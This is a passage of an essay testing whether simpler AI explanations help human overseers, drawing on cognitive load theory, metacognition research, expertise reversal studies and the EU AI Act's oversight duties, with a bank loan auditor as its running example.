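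She may also find a shortcut that lowers her load but leaves her with less understanding. In 1998, Sweller and colleagues described students who learn to solve a/b = c by moving b to the other side. This takes much less working memory than considering why both sides can be multiplied by b, but the students don't understand the procedure. The auditor could similarly just add up the rows of the chart. This is easy and gives the right score for the applicant in front of her, so she has no obvious reason to use her spare capacity to check whether the rows interact.

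Some designers have tried to make people think about an AI's advice before accepting it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested such designs, called cognitive forcing functions, on 199 people. These included asking people to decide for themselves before seeing the AI's advice and making them wait for it. With these designs, people relied on wrong advice less often than those who saw the advice with an explanation. However, people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, and the designs helped people who enjoy demanding thought more than others.

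Gajos and Lena Mamykina then tested whether people learn from AI explanations, in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022). Participants made decisions about nutrition with help from a simulated AI. In one experiment, they saw a recommendation and an explanation before they chose. In another, they chose first and then saw both. Their decisions improved in both experiments, but they did not learn. In a third experiment, they saw an explanation without a recommendation and had to work out the answer. They made better decisions and also learned.

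This is evidence against the second premise as a general claim. People who had a recommendation could have spent their capacity on understanding the explanation, but apparently they didn't, perhaps because they already had the answer. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that the people without a recommendation learned because they needed the explanation to reach a decision. Their participants were learning about food, though, not about how an AI works. The study also predates the widespread use of chatbots, which give a recommendation to anyone who asks.

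A bank could use the same idea by showing the auditor the applicant's file and the chart of deductions but hiding the score and decision. It could then ask her to predict what would happen if the applicant cleared his debts. Answering would take effort, and she could not get it right just by adding up the rows. She would also need to see the model's answer afterwards, since the participants playing lenders in Chromik and colleagues' online study stayed confident until they saw their results.

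### Simulating the reader

Another way to predict what people will learn from an explanation is to simulate how they reason with it. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 university students to think aloud while they predicted an AI's classifications from tables of five attributes. Students who saw feature attributions all added them up. Students who saw only how important each attribute was, not the direction of its effect, used several strategies. Some looked for similar cases they had already seen. Others ignored the attributes' values and learned patterns in the importance scores, which the researchers consider a mistake. A few became confused and stopped using the explanation.

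The researchers turned these strategies into programs that draw on remembered cases. In their basic model, a remembered case has more influence if it resembles the new one and if the person saw it recently:

weight of a remembered case = e^(−α × difference) ÷ (time since seen)^λ

Here α controls how much the difference between the cases matters, and λ controls how quickly memories fade. The model ignores cases that have faded too far. The probability that the person will predict a refusal is the weight of the remembered refusals divided by the weight of all remembered cases. Suppose the auditor saw a refusal 4 minutes ago and an approval 16 minutes ago, and both resemble the new application equally. If λ is 0.5, the refusal has twice the weight of the approval, so the model gives a two-thirds probability that she will predict another refusal.

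This approach can predict specific mistakes, which cognitive load theory can't. The element count shows only that the loan chart is easy to read. A simulated reader who adds up the attributions would get 59 and predict a refusal, which is the mistake the auditor made.

*Rules or Weights?* presents CoXAM, a larger model by the same three researchers. It covers explanations that give each attribute a weight, those in the form of a decision tree, and a combination of both. CoXAM includes seven strategies that the researchers identified by interviewing 24 students. It chooses among them by weighing how likely each is to give the right answer against how long it takes. The model therefore includes a reader's decision to save effort, which Kalyuga leaves out of cognitive load theory.

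The researchers then collected 27,600 answers from 340 people, who predicted an AI's judgments of wine or mushrooms and looked for changes that would alter them. Weights helped most with wine, where the attributes had roughly linear effects, and rules helped most with mushrooms, where the effects were not linear. People found rules harder to recall than to read, so their predictions were less accurate when they had to work from memory. They were also worse at finding a change that would alter the AI's answer than at predicting that answer. CoXAM reproduced most of these results.

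The researchers measured how well the model fits by summing −ln(probability) over all the answers people chose, using the probability the model gave to each one. A lower total is better. An answer the model gave a probability of 80% adds 0.22, and one it gave 20% adds 1.61. CoXAM had a lower total than four simpler stand-ins for a human reader, including a decision tree and a linear regression. It also had the lowest score on the Bayesian information criterion, which adds a penalty for every adjustable parameter. Bin Rawshan and colleagues report that CoAX also fits people's decisions better than machine-learning stand-ins.

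Beating simple rivals is a modest achievement, and the researchers calibrated and evaluated CoXAM on the same large study. They could also add a new strategy whenever people behave unexpectedly, much as a load theorist can call a load germane. But an extra strategy with its own parameters worsens the score unless it improves the predictions enough to compensate.

For now, these models apply to tables with five or six attributes and to readers without special training. To simulate an auditor reading a ten-page reasoning trace, researchers would first have to find out what strategies auditors use. The models predict the answers people give, but to test whether confidence rises only with understanding, researchers would also need to predict how sure people feel about those answers.

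## Mental effort as a cue to confidence

The third premise is that the overseer's confidence rises only as their understanding does. Cognitive load theory predicts how much people will learn from a lesson and how hard they will have to work, but not how much they will think they have learned. Predicting that requires a theory from the study of metacognition, which is how people judge and manage their own thinking.

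Researchers on cognitive load usually accept people's reports of how hard they worked as a fair measure, while researchers on metacognition check people's reports of how well they did against their actual performance. *Looking at Mental Effort Appraisals through a Metacognitive Lens* (Scheiter, Ackerman and Hoogerheide, 2020) summarises the results of those checks. Children, adolescents and adults are typically overconfident, and people are only moderately good at telling their own successes from their failures.

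### Judging understanding by ease

According to a widely accepted account that the psychologist Asher Koriat set out in 1997, people can't inspect their memories to see how well they know something, so they infer it from cues, such as how familiar the material seems or how quickly an answer comes to mind. After reading about the loan model, the auditor could judge how well she understands it by asking herself whether she could explain it to a colleague. That would be a better guide than how smoothly the reading went, which people often use instead.

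Judging an answer by how easily it comes to mind is usually sensible, because people tend to answer quickly when they know the answer. It misleads them when something other than knowledge makes the answer come quickly. In *Comparing Mental Effort, Difficulty, and Confidence Appraisals in Problem-Solving*, Hoch, Sidi and colleagues (2023) describe a 1993 experiment in which people read a list of words before taking a general knowledge test. For some questions, the list included a related but wrong answer. People assumed their quick answers were correct, whether or not the list had included a wrong answer to the question.

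### Joining the two theories

*Synthesizing Cognitive Load and Self-regulation Theory* (de Bruin, Roelle and colleagues, 2020) proposes the effort monitoring and regulation framework to connect this research with cognitive load theory. The framework distinguishes two levels of thinking. At the object level, the auditor reads the chart and tries to work out the rule. At the meta level, she monitors her progress and decides whether to continue, try another approach or stop. Cognitive load is connected to both levels. The effort of reading the chart is one of the cues she monitors, and the monitoring itself uses some of her working memory.

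The framework has three research questions: how people monitor their effort, how they regulate it, and how teachers can keep the load manageable when students have to do both while learning. The third premise depends mainly on the first question, whose answer depends on how people interpret their effort. Data-driven effort is what the material requires, such as searching a badly arranged display for a key. People tend to take it as a sign that they are learning poorly. Goal-driven effort is what a person chooses to invest, perhaps because the applicant has appealed and the auditor wants to be certain. People may take it as a sign that they are learning well.

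A better layout removes data-driven effort. If the auditor takes the reduced effort as a sign of learning, her confidence will rise whether or not she uses the freed working memory to build a schema. She would be less likely to be overconfident if she could tell why the chart had become easier to read, because a simple rule is a good reason for confidence, much better than a tidy layout. But de Bruin and colleagues say it is unclear whether people can distinguish the types of load while monitoring their learning.

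A redesign could even make a previously useful cue misleading. Suppose the auditor has used the same display for years. The rules she finds easy to follow on it are mostly simple ones, so ease has been a reasonable guide to whether she understands them. The bank then introduces a clearer display that makes every rule easier to read, including the one that combines income, debts and time in the job. That rule is still as complicated as before. If she still takes the same level of ease as a sign that she understands a rule, she will overestimate how well she understands this one.

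People can make the opposite mistake when learning takes more effort. In *Perceiving effort as poor learning*, Kirk-Johnson (2019) had people try different ways of studying, such as rereading and testing themselves. Those who found a strategy more effortful thought it taught them less and were less likely to choose it for future study. In one of the studies, however, people who chose the more effortful strategy remembered more in the long term. Similarly, an auditor might dislike a display that hides the score and has her predict it, and might think she learned less from it even if she learned more.

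### How closely confidence follows effort

In a 2020 meta-analysis, Martine Baars and her colleagues pooled 46 papers on effort and people's judgments of their own learning, including predictions of their later test performance and confidence in answers they had already given. The average correlation was about −0.35, so people who reported or showed more effort tended to be less confident. Correcting for studies that seemed to be missing from the literature weakened the correlation to −0.23.

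The correlation was stronger when people were solving problems than when they were learning words. It was weaker when researchers encouraged goal-driven effort, and no longer significant when they offered incentives or imposed time pressure. The auditor has a deadline and is paid to get decisions right, so she may rely less on ease than a student does. But a correlation that isn't significant may still differ from zero, and Baars and her colleagues did not find the significant positive correlation that goal-driven effort might have produced.

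Low confidence after hard work would be justified if people who work harder really do learn less. In *The Relation Between Perceived Mental Effort, Monitoring Judgments, and Learning Outcomes*, David, Biwer and colleagues (2024) therefore added test results to the analysis. They fitted a statistical model in which effort is related to people's judgments, and their judgments are related to how much they learned. The first path was −0.19 and the second was 0.29, both in standard deviations. Multiplying them gives the indirect relation between effort and learning:

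−0.19 × 0.29 ≈ −0.055

David and colleagues report this as −0.05. If one auditor's effort is a standard deviation lower than another's, the model predicts that her confidence will be 0.19 standard deviations higher and her test score about 0.055 higher, a difference in confidence roughly three and a half times the difference in score. If confidence and scores both have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, her confidence will be 3.8 points higher and her score 1.1 points higher, adding 2.7 points to her overconfidence.

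This calculation depends heavily on assuming that confidence and scores vary equally. Multiplying by 0.29 always gives a smaller number, so the model would show a smaller difference in learning than in confidence even if everyone were perfectly calibrated. If the standard deviation were only about 6 points for confidence and still 20 for scores, confidence and scores would both be about 1.1 points higher, and overconfidence would not change. The published paths alone therefore don't show that people who find something easier are more overconfident.

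### A lecture on statistics

In *Dissociations between data-driven and goal-driven effort reports*, Van Kessel, Ashburner and Risko (2023) report the missing figures from an experiment in which people watched an 11-minute video lecture introducing statistics. Participants rated how much effort the lecture had required and, separately, how much they had chosen to put in. They then predicted their scores on a 12-question test and took it. The 182 people in the final analysis predicted 62% on average and scored 58%. The standard deviations were 21 points for predictions and 23 for scores, so the assumption that the two vary equally was about right for this group.

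The results themselves are more favourable to the third premise than the meta-analysis is. Required effort had a correlation of −0.41 with predicted scores and −0.35 with actual scores. People who found the lecture easier were more confident with good reason. Someone who rated required effort one standard deviation lower would be expected to predict a score about 9 points higher (0.41 × 21) and to score about 8 points higher (0.35 × 23).

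However, everyone in this experiment watched the same lecture, so the differences in effort must have come largely from the participants. Someone who already knows some statistics will find the lecture easier and also do better on the test. When a bank redesigns a display for the same auditor, her effort may fall by as much as the gap between two of these participants, without any corresponding change in what she knows.

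The effort people chose to invest was a worse guide to their scores. Among people who thought the lecture had required the same effort, those who had chosen to invest more predicted higher scores (a correlation of 0.32) but did not score significantly higher (0.10). An auditor who has spent an afternoon on one refusal may therefore have another reason to be overconfident, which is that she remembers how hard she tried.

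### Does ease cause confidence?

None of these correlations proves that reducing effort makes people more confident, because confidence could instead lower the effort people report. Hoch and colleagues describe three experiments in which researchers told some people that they had done well on a problem and others that they had done badly, regardless of how they had actually done. Those told they had done well reported putting in less effort. People who believe they have succeeded may therefore remember the work as easier than it was.

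Effort and confidence ratings may also depend on the same cue. Hoch and colleagues ran three experiments with logic and reasoning problems. After each problem, some participants rated their effort, others the difficulty and others their confidence. Response time was related to all three ratings, but more closely to effort and difficulty than to confidence. If people judge both their effort and their success partly by how long a problem took, the two ratings will be correlated even if neither affects the other. The link between response time and effort ratings is also a problem for cognitive load researchers who treat those ratings as a direct measure of load.

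Even the order of effort, judgment and learning is uncertain. David and colleagues place people's judgments between their effort and their learning. In *Analysing the Relationship Between Mental Load or Mental Effort and Metacomprehension*, Schnaubert and Schneider (2021) argue that people's understanding should come before their judgments of it. They gave 156 people learning material with the text inside the picture, the text apart from the picture, or separate pieces that learners had to put together themselves. Mental load and mental effort were related to how well people thought they understood, even after the researchers accounted for how well they actually did. For effort, the relation seemed to depend on the layout. The researchers assigned the layouts at random but did not manipulate how much effort people felt, so they could not establish cause and effect.

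Experiments that change the feeling of effort provide better evidence. In 2009 Koriat and Ravit Nussinson asked students to draw their eyebrows together while they studied, which creates a feeling of effort. The students rated their learning lower, though the material was the same.

The 2018 meta-analysis of hard-to-read fonts is more relevant to designers, because the fonts made people less confident of what they had learned without changing how much they learned. A designer who replaces an awkward font with a clear one can therefore expect readers to become more confident without learning more. This may be partly because readers believe clear print helps, rather than because they notice that reading takes less effort, but in either case the added confidence doesn't come from better understanding.

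This is enough to reject the third premise as a general rule. People's confidence is related to what they know, but a change in presentation can raise or lower it without changing what they know. How often this happens with changes that designers of explanations would actually make is a separate question.

### Pictures and certainty

Adding a picture is one such change. In *Multimedia effect in problem solving*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2021) pooled experiments in which people solved problems with or without a picture that illustrated or replaced part of the text. Pictures raised accuracy by 0.32 standard deviations and certainty by 0.74, which at face value is more than twice as much.

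The figure for certainty is much less reliable than the one for accuracy. It comes from only four comparisons, one of which measured how difficult people thought the problems were rather than how sure they were of their answers. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.27 to 1.20, so the effect on certainty might not be larger than the effect on accuracy.

A newer meta-analysis suggests that this may be the case. In *Multimedia effects in testing*, Schewior and Lindner (2026) pooled 42 studies and separated the pictures by type:

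| Effect, in standard deviations | Performance | Metacognition | Time on task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures showing what the text describes | 0.35 | 0.32 | −0.01 |
| Decorative pictures | −0.02 | 0.22 | −0.10 |

Pictures that show what the text describes affect people's performance and their judgments of their performance almost equally. This weakens the claim that pictures raise certainty more than accuracy, and is roughly what the third premise predicts. These pictures also didn't make people faster, so there is no sign that answering more quickly made them more confident.

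Decorative pictures would be a better test of whether presentation alone can raise confidence, because they contain nothing that helps with the problem. None of their effects was significant. For metacognition, the reported p-value of 0.382 implies a 95% interval from roughly −0.3 to 0.7. Decorative pictures might therefore make people considerably more confident, or they might have no effect on confidence.

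In these studies, people could generally see the picture while they worked on the problem. An overseer may instead learn from an illustrated explanation and later judge a case without it. *An integrative study on learning and testing with multimedia* (Lindner, Eitel and colleagues, 2021) tested both situations by giving 129 university students text with pictures during learning, during the test, both times or neither time. Pictures improved performance only when students had them both times, but they raised confidence even when performance did not improve. With so few students across four conditions, the researchers could have missed a small improvement. Still, the result suggests that the reassuring figures from the newer meta-analysis may not apply to an auditor who has closed the explanation.

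### Four possible results of a redesign

When a designer changes an explanation, the load may or may not fall, and the reader's understanding may or may not rise. Cognitive load theory leads designers to expect the two to go together, at least when the material is complex. It says nothing about confidence in any of the four cases, so people who use it to argue for easier explanations have to add the third premise. The joined theory, meaning cognitive load theory combined with the claim that people treat ease as a sign of understanding, makes different predictions:

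| Load | Understanding | Confidence: load theory alone | Confidence: load theory with the third premise | Confidence: joined theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Rises | No prediction | Rises | Rises |
| Falls | Does not rise | No prediction | Does not rise | **Rises** |
| Does not fall | Rises | No prediction | Rises | Rises less, or even falls |
| Does not fall | Does not rise | No prediction | Does not rise | Does not rise |

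Only the joined theory predicts confidence without understanding in the case marked in bold. The two theories also differ on the third case, in which people learn from something that feels like hard work. The joined theory predicts that they will underrate what they have learned, as Kirk-Johnson's participants underrated the more effortful ways of studying. The bold case is more dangerous for oversight, because the auditor stops checking while there is still something to find.

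Changing an awkward font to a clear one is the best-supported example of the bold case. Studies of AI explanations have come close to finding others. Schröppel's readers found self-contained reasoning steps easier to use but did not judge solutions better with them. However, he did not measure load. Bhambri and colleagues found that summaries took less effort and made people feel they understood more, but they did not test comprehension. The ReTrace study measured both load and comprehension, but its problems were too easy to show whether the diagrams helped people judge the model's answers.

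The joined theory could also become too flexible, because it allows effort to lower confidence when it is data-driven and to raise it when it is goal-driven. If an auditor works harder, a researcher could wait to see whether her confidence rises or falls and then label her effort to match. Critics found the same problem with germane load. David and colleagues could not resolve it by comparing subgroups of studies, since they found no significant differences and had few studies in each subgroup.

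*Developing the Mental Effort and Load–Translingual Scale (MEL-TS)* (Endres, Bender et al., 2025) presents questions that distinguish the effort people deliberately invest from the load they passively feel. A researcher could use them to decide which kind of effort a display produces before looking at anyone's confidence.

Researchers would also need to test people who have something at stake, because the joined theory matters most for them. In *Cognitive Load and Challenges in Self-regulation*, de Bruin, Janssen and colleagues (2025) suggest that people may suppress or ignore feelings of effort when a goal is very important to them. If so, an auditor who could lose her job over a bad decision may not take an easy chart as a sign that she understands the model. If a clearer chart lowered the load on such auditors but changed neither their accuracy nor their confidence, the theory's prediction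 would be wrong for them.

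## The overseer's expertise

Cognitive load theory itself contradicts the fourth premise, that a better explanation works whatever the overseer already knows. Since the mid-1990s, its researchers have found that teaching methods that help beginners can fail to help students who know more, and can even hold them back. They call this the expertise reversal effect.

### How help becomes a burden

A person with a schema for a task can use it to decide what to look at and what to do next. A beginner has no schema, so she has to search by trial and error unless someone gives her instructions. *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) describes instructions as a partial substitute for the missing schema. Someone who already has the schema and also gets the instructions has two sources of guidance on the same point, and she must use working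 memory to check whether they agree without learning anything from it.

Suppose the bank adds a note to the loan chart explaining that the rows for income, debts and time in the job together show one penalty, which applies only when all three conditions hold. Without the note, a new auditor will misread the chart. A colleague who has worked with the model for years already treats the rule as a single element. For her, the note adds extraneous load, because she has to break the rule back down into its conditions and match each one with what she remembers.

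This resembles the redundancy effect, except that one of the two copies is in the reader's memory, so a designer has to know the reader to find the repetition. The experienced colleague could also skip the note, so the effect should be weaker when people can easily ignore the help.

Prior knowledge can also cause trouble because, as Kalyuga points out, people tend to rely on whatever knowledge is easiest to apply, even if it is wrong for the task. An auditor who has always thought of debt as a risk in its own right will find nothing odd in a separate row of −7 for debts.

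### How large the reversal is

The main evidence is a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod. According to Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, they pooled 176 effect sizes from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Students with little prior knowledge learned 0.505 standard deviations more with strong support than with weak support, while students with a lot of prior knowledge learned 0.428 standard deviations less. The average beginner with strong support would outscore about 69% of beginners with weak support, but the average knowledgeable student with strong support would outscore only about 33% of similar students with weak support.

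On average, then, support goes from helping to hurting. The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities, so adults working with numbers might be especially prone to it. But "knowledgeable" is relative to the task. Kalyuga uses "expertise" to mean fluency in one class of tasks, so by his definition a preschool child can be an expert at folding paper. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* likewise distinguishes this from high-level professional expertise. An auditor with twenty years in banking may still be a beginner at reading this model's explanations.

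The results of individual studies also conflict. *The Effects of Question Prompts and Worked Examples* cites one in which worked examples were particularly good at teaching mathematical argument to students who already knew more, perhaps because those students could tell which information mattered.

Simonsmeier, Flaig and colleagues (2021), in *Domain-specific prior knowledge and learning*, found how little anyone can predict from prior knowledge alone. They pooled 8,776 effect sizes. People who knew more before learning also tended to know more afterwards, with a correlation of 0.53, but that would be true even if nobody had learned anything. To measure learning itself, the researchers looked at how much of the possible improvement each person made:

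normalised gain = (score after − score before) ÷ (maximum score − score before)

Someone who goes from 80% to 90% has a normalised gain of one half, and so does someone who goes from 0% to 50%, although the second person has improved by five times as many percentage points. The average correlation between prior knowledge and normalised gain was only −0.06, but the 95% prediction interval, the range in which the correlation from a new study would probably fall, ran from −0.69 to 0.62. Greater prior knowledge therefore goes with much higher normalised gains in some settings and much lower gains in others.

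Simonsmeier and colleagues list reasons why prior knowledge can help or hinder learning. It directs attention and lets people group new information into larger units. But even when it is correct, it can make them look only at the features that mattered in the past, so that they miss a better solution.

### Three kinds of expertise

An overseer may be an expert in the subject that the AI system deals with, such as lending or medicine. She may instead be an expert in machine learning, or in the particular tool that produces the explanations. Suppose the bank considers three notes for the loan chart, and three people will read it, each of whom has only one of these kinds of expertise:

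| Note | Loan officer | Machine-learning engineer | Regular user of the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, high debts and a new job are a risky combination | Knows this | Needs the note | Needs the note |
| A model can penalise a combination without penalising each part | Needs the note | Knows this | Needs the note |
| The chart divides a joint penalty among the features involved | Needs the note | Needs the note | Knows this |

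The theory predicts that if the bank removed the first note, the loan officer would do better and the engineer worse. Removing the second should have the opposite effect. The theory therefore doesn't imply that experts as a group should get shorter explanations.

Expertise in one area may not carry over to another. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) reports that experts process familiar information faster and more accurately than novices, but lose this advantage in unfamiliar domains. The auditor who predicted a score of 59 might know a great deal about both lending and models and still not know how SHAP divides a joint penalty. If the bank judged her by her CV, it would probably leave out the note she needed. It could better judge what she needs by asking her what would happen if the applicant cleared his debts.

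Studies of AI explanations often seem to conflict because they define expertise differently. According to *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, expert users usually gain more from explanations than novices do. This need not contradict expertise reversal, because an explanation that assumes some knowledge of machine learning will help people who have it. The reversal should appear only when the explanation repeats what the expert already knows.

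### Minecraft players and radiologists

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to a direct test of expertise reversal with AI explanations. Thirty people built a house in the video game Minecraft as quickly as they could, with an AI partner that collected materials. Each person did this three times: without an explanation, with a short phrase about the partner's current behaviour, and with a decision tree showing how it chose what to do. The researchers classed 17 people as experts and 13 as novices, based on how fast each had built the house alone.

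Novices finished significantly faster with the short phrase than with no explanation, but not with the decision tree. Experts took significantly longer with explanations than without. They were also slower when the display included the AI's guess about what the player was doing. Participants as a whole still rated the partner with the decision tree as more intelligent than the one with no explanation.

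The theory predicts this pattern but may be wrong about the cause. Players had to read the display while the clock was running, so experts may have lost time just by looking at it, whether or not it repeated what they knew. In a separate experiment with 48 people, the decision tree helped participants understand the AI and predict what it would do next. An explanation can therefore improve understanding without improving speed, and an auditor without a time limit might accept that. Also, the experts' experience was with Minecraft, and the AI partner was new to them.

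A later game experiment had a similar but inconclusive result. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), the 24 participants who received explanations averaged 114 points and the 14 who did not averaged 125, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.087).

Doctors reading X-rays showed no reversal. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 222 physicians correct diagnostic advice, sometimes with a mark on the X-ray showing where the problem was. The mark improved accuracy by 5.66% among emergency and internal medicine physicians, which was significant, and by 3.41% among radiologists, which was not. Those figures are close enough that the mark may have helped both groups about equally, and the researchers' statistical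 model did not test whether the benefit differed. On the hardest case, the mark seemed to help radiologists substantially. This can fit the theory, since even an expert may have no ready schema for an unusual X-ray.

The marks hardly changed anyone's confidence, but radiologists were more confident, by 0.32 points on a seven-point scale, when the researchers labelled the advice as coming from an AI instead of a human. Their accuracy did not rise significantly. Their expertise evidently did not stop the label from raising their confidence. Because all the advice was correct, the experiment can't show whether radiologists would have been better than the others at rejecting bad advice.

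### Ten clinicians and an unfamiliar explanation

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from ultrasound images of the head. They judged 65 images first without AI, then with an AI's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation. The explanation marked parts of the image and showed similar parts of images from the AI's training data. The three stages were at least a day apart.

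| | Alone | With the AI's estimate | With an explanation too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Answers within the AI's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight given to the AI's estimate | not applicable | 0.65 | 0.71 |

The last row measures reliance. A value of 0 means that the clinician kept her original answer, and 1 means that she adopted the AI's:

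weight = (first answer − revised answer) ÷ (first answer − AI's answer)

If she first says 200 days, the AI says 220 and she revises her answer to 213, the weight is 0.65.

The AI's estimate made clinicians much more accurate. Adding the explanation raised their confidence by 0.06 points but had no significant effect on their error or their reliance. The AI alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better to copy it. The rise in confidence is weak evidence against the third premise, because it was small and everyone saw the explanations last. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that some participants may have been more confident simply because they were doing the task for the third time. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports a similar pattern in another three-stage experiment. Averaged over several types of explanation, confidence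 rose from 3.61 to 3.81 with an explanation, while accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%.

The clinicians' individual results varied widely around the averages. With explanations, six became more accurate, by up to 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by up to 4.6 days. One clinician went from agreeing with the AI on 49% of images to agreeing on 98%. Another went from 97% to 69% and said that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Based on the ten individual changes, the true average effect could plausibly range from an improvement of about 4.5 days to a deterioration of about 1.7 days.

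Nothing the researchers had recorded beforehand, including age, clinical experience and opinions of AI, predicted who would benefit. With only ten people, though, a correlation would have had to exceed about 0.63 to be significant. Clinicians who said afterwards that the explanations had helped them tended to have improved more (a correlation of 0.74), and this was the only good predictor. It favours the third premise, since the clinicians seem to have had some idea of whether they were doing better. There were exceptions, such as the clinician whose accuracy fell the most but who had found it "interesting seeing visually how the AI concluded" the age.

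These participants were experts in sonography, but sonographers normally measure the head and compare the result with a growth chart. They don't train to judge age by eye, and Nicolson and colleagues say of this task that "no experts exist". None of the participants had used heatmaps to analyse images before. The researchers suggest that the unfamiliar format added extraneous load, but they did not measure load.

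The clinicians' comments suggest a second possibility, that the AI's reasoning conflicted with their own. One objected that the AI was using an area that nobody can analyse with the naked eye. Kalyuga's account of expertise reversal includes conflicts of this kind, in which an expert has to reconcile an established way of thinking with a different one in the material. A better layout would not remove that conflict. To tell the two possibilities apart, researchers could first train some clinicians to read heatmaps. Training should help if the format was the problem, but if the AI's reasoning conflicts with theirs, clinicians may still struggle even when they can read the heatmaps well.

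### Data scientists and their own tools

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied how people who build models use explanations of them. They gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Some used SHAP to examine it. Others used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate effect for each feature and shows those effects directly in charts.

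The researchers had planted problems in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike in predicted income at that age. Only four of the 11 participants noticed this problem. One of the others saw the spike and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants identified 2.5 of six problems, yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

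In a survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience, 5.6% accurately described what the score axis meant in a chart explaining a single prediction, and 16.4% gave a partly accurate answer. More than half didn't understand the axis at all, and often thought it showed the model's prediction. All the participants had access to a tutorial. Knowing about machine learning evidently doesn't make someone an expert in a particular tool.

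Other results from the survey fit the theory better. People who used the GAM reported less load than people who used SHAP, answered more questions about the charts correctly and were more confident that they understood them. Across the whole survey, confidence in understanding the charts correlated with accuracy at 0.49. The first three premises predict this pattern. But the GAM was also a simpler model. Like the bank's separate scoring rule, it had no interactions to understand, so its users may have had less intrinsic load as well as a better display. The accuracy questions also tested only whether people could read the charts, for instance by naming the third most important feature, not whether they understood the model.

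People with more machine-learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less inclined to think that the explanations and the model were reasonable. These findings come from an exploratory analysis, and the correlations between experience and judging the explanations and the model reasonable were small (−0.17 and −0.27). The findings also don't show that experienced people learned more from the explanations. They may have scored higher because of what they already knew, which could also account for Simonsmeier's correlation of 0.53. Testing for expertise reversal would require a group of experienced people who worked without the charts.

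### Who clinicians think needs explanations

Clinicians' own views broadly match the theory. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 doctors and nurses from Australian intensive care units about a tool that predicts when a patient will deteriorate. One senior nurse said of junior staff that "they're the ones who need the explanations more so than the senior people". Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most while people are getting to know a tool, and less as they gain experience and see that its predictions are reliable.

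Only two of the 14 clinicians mentioned experience as a reason for needing explanations, while six mentioned the complexity of the patient's condition or the decision. The researchers interviewed each clinician only once, so they did not observe anyone's need for explanations declining. The clinicians described what they would want, which may differ from what would improve their decisions.

In cognitive load theory, an expert can do without an explanation because she already has the schema. The clinicians instead expected to need fewer explanations because they would have learned to trust the tool. Similarly, an auditor whose loan model has been right for five years may stop reading its explanations without ever having understood the model.

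Seven of the clinicians wanted explanations that were simple, short and optional. Making explanations optional is a sensible response to expertise reversal because people can skip what they already know, but it works only if they can recognize gaps in their knowledge.

### Do experts resist the illusion?

Experts might at least be better at recognising the limits of their understanding. In 2026 two researchers proposed an experiment to test this. They expect counterfactual explanations to produce a stronger illusion of explanatory depth than lists of important features, because counterfactuals are simple and intuitive. They also expect subject experts to be less susceptible, because experts already know which features matter. They plan to randomly assign participants to one type of explanation and compare how well people think they understand with how well they actually understand. They have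 not yet published results.

Research on other topics gives reason to doubt that the experts will do better. *The Curse of Expertise* (2016) found that people with more education judged their ability to explain things fairly accurately in general, but overestimated it for topics in their own field of study. The paper's explanation is that they failed to notice how much detail they had forgotten. It inferred this overestimation from people's surprise after they tried to explain something, so the doubts that Meyers and colleagues raised about falling ratings may apply here too.

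Expertise in machine learning may offer more protection. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* cites a study in which AI novices were more likely than experts to be satisfied with explanations when they shouldn't have been. Together with the scepticism of Kaur's more experienced participants, this suggests that knowing how models go wrong makes people more cautious. A loan officer's knowledge of lending might not have the same effect, because she can use what she knows about borrowers to fill the gaps in an explanation.

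The proposed experiment could miss this if its questions covered only cases in which the model behaves as a sensible lender would. Suppose a loan officer reads that a rejected applicant would have been approved with debts under £10,000. She agrees that heavy debts are dangerous, so she expects the model to take points off a well-paid applicant who owes the same amount. But the model takes no points off for debt when an applicant's income is above £30,000.

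## The overseer's task

The fifth premise is that the overseer's task requires a schema. A student learns something so that she will remember it for the test, but the bank's auditor has to decide this afternoon whether a refusal is sound. If the two missed payments on the file belong to a previous tenant, she needs to find that out before she signs, which matters much more than whether she remembers the scoring rule next month.

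Her other duty is closer to a student's, because the bank wants her opinion of the whole model and she can't give one without knowing how it works. European law will soon require both abilities.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. Companies must design these systems so that overseers can understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly, stay aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems, and override or stop the system.

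These duties do not apply yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that a new regulation left the oversight duties unchanged but postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, they now apply from August 2028.

The article mentions understanding a system alongside noticing its failures. A bank might assume that auditors trained to understand a system will also notice when it fails. The fifth premise rests on the same assumption.

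### Learning and checking

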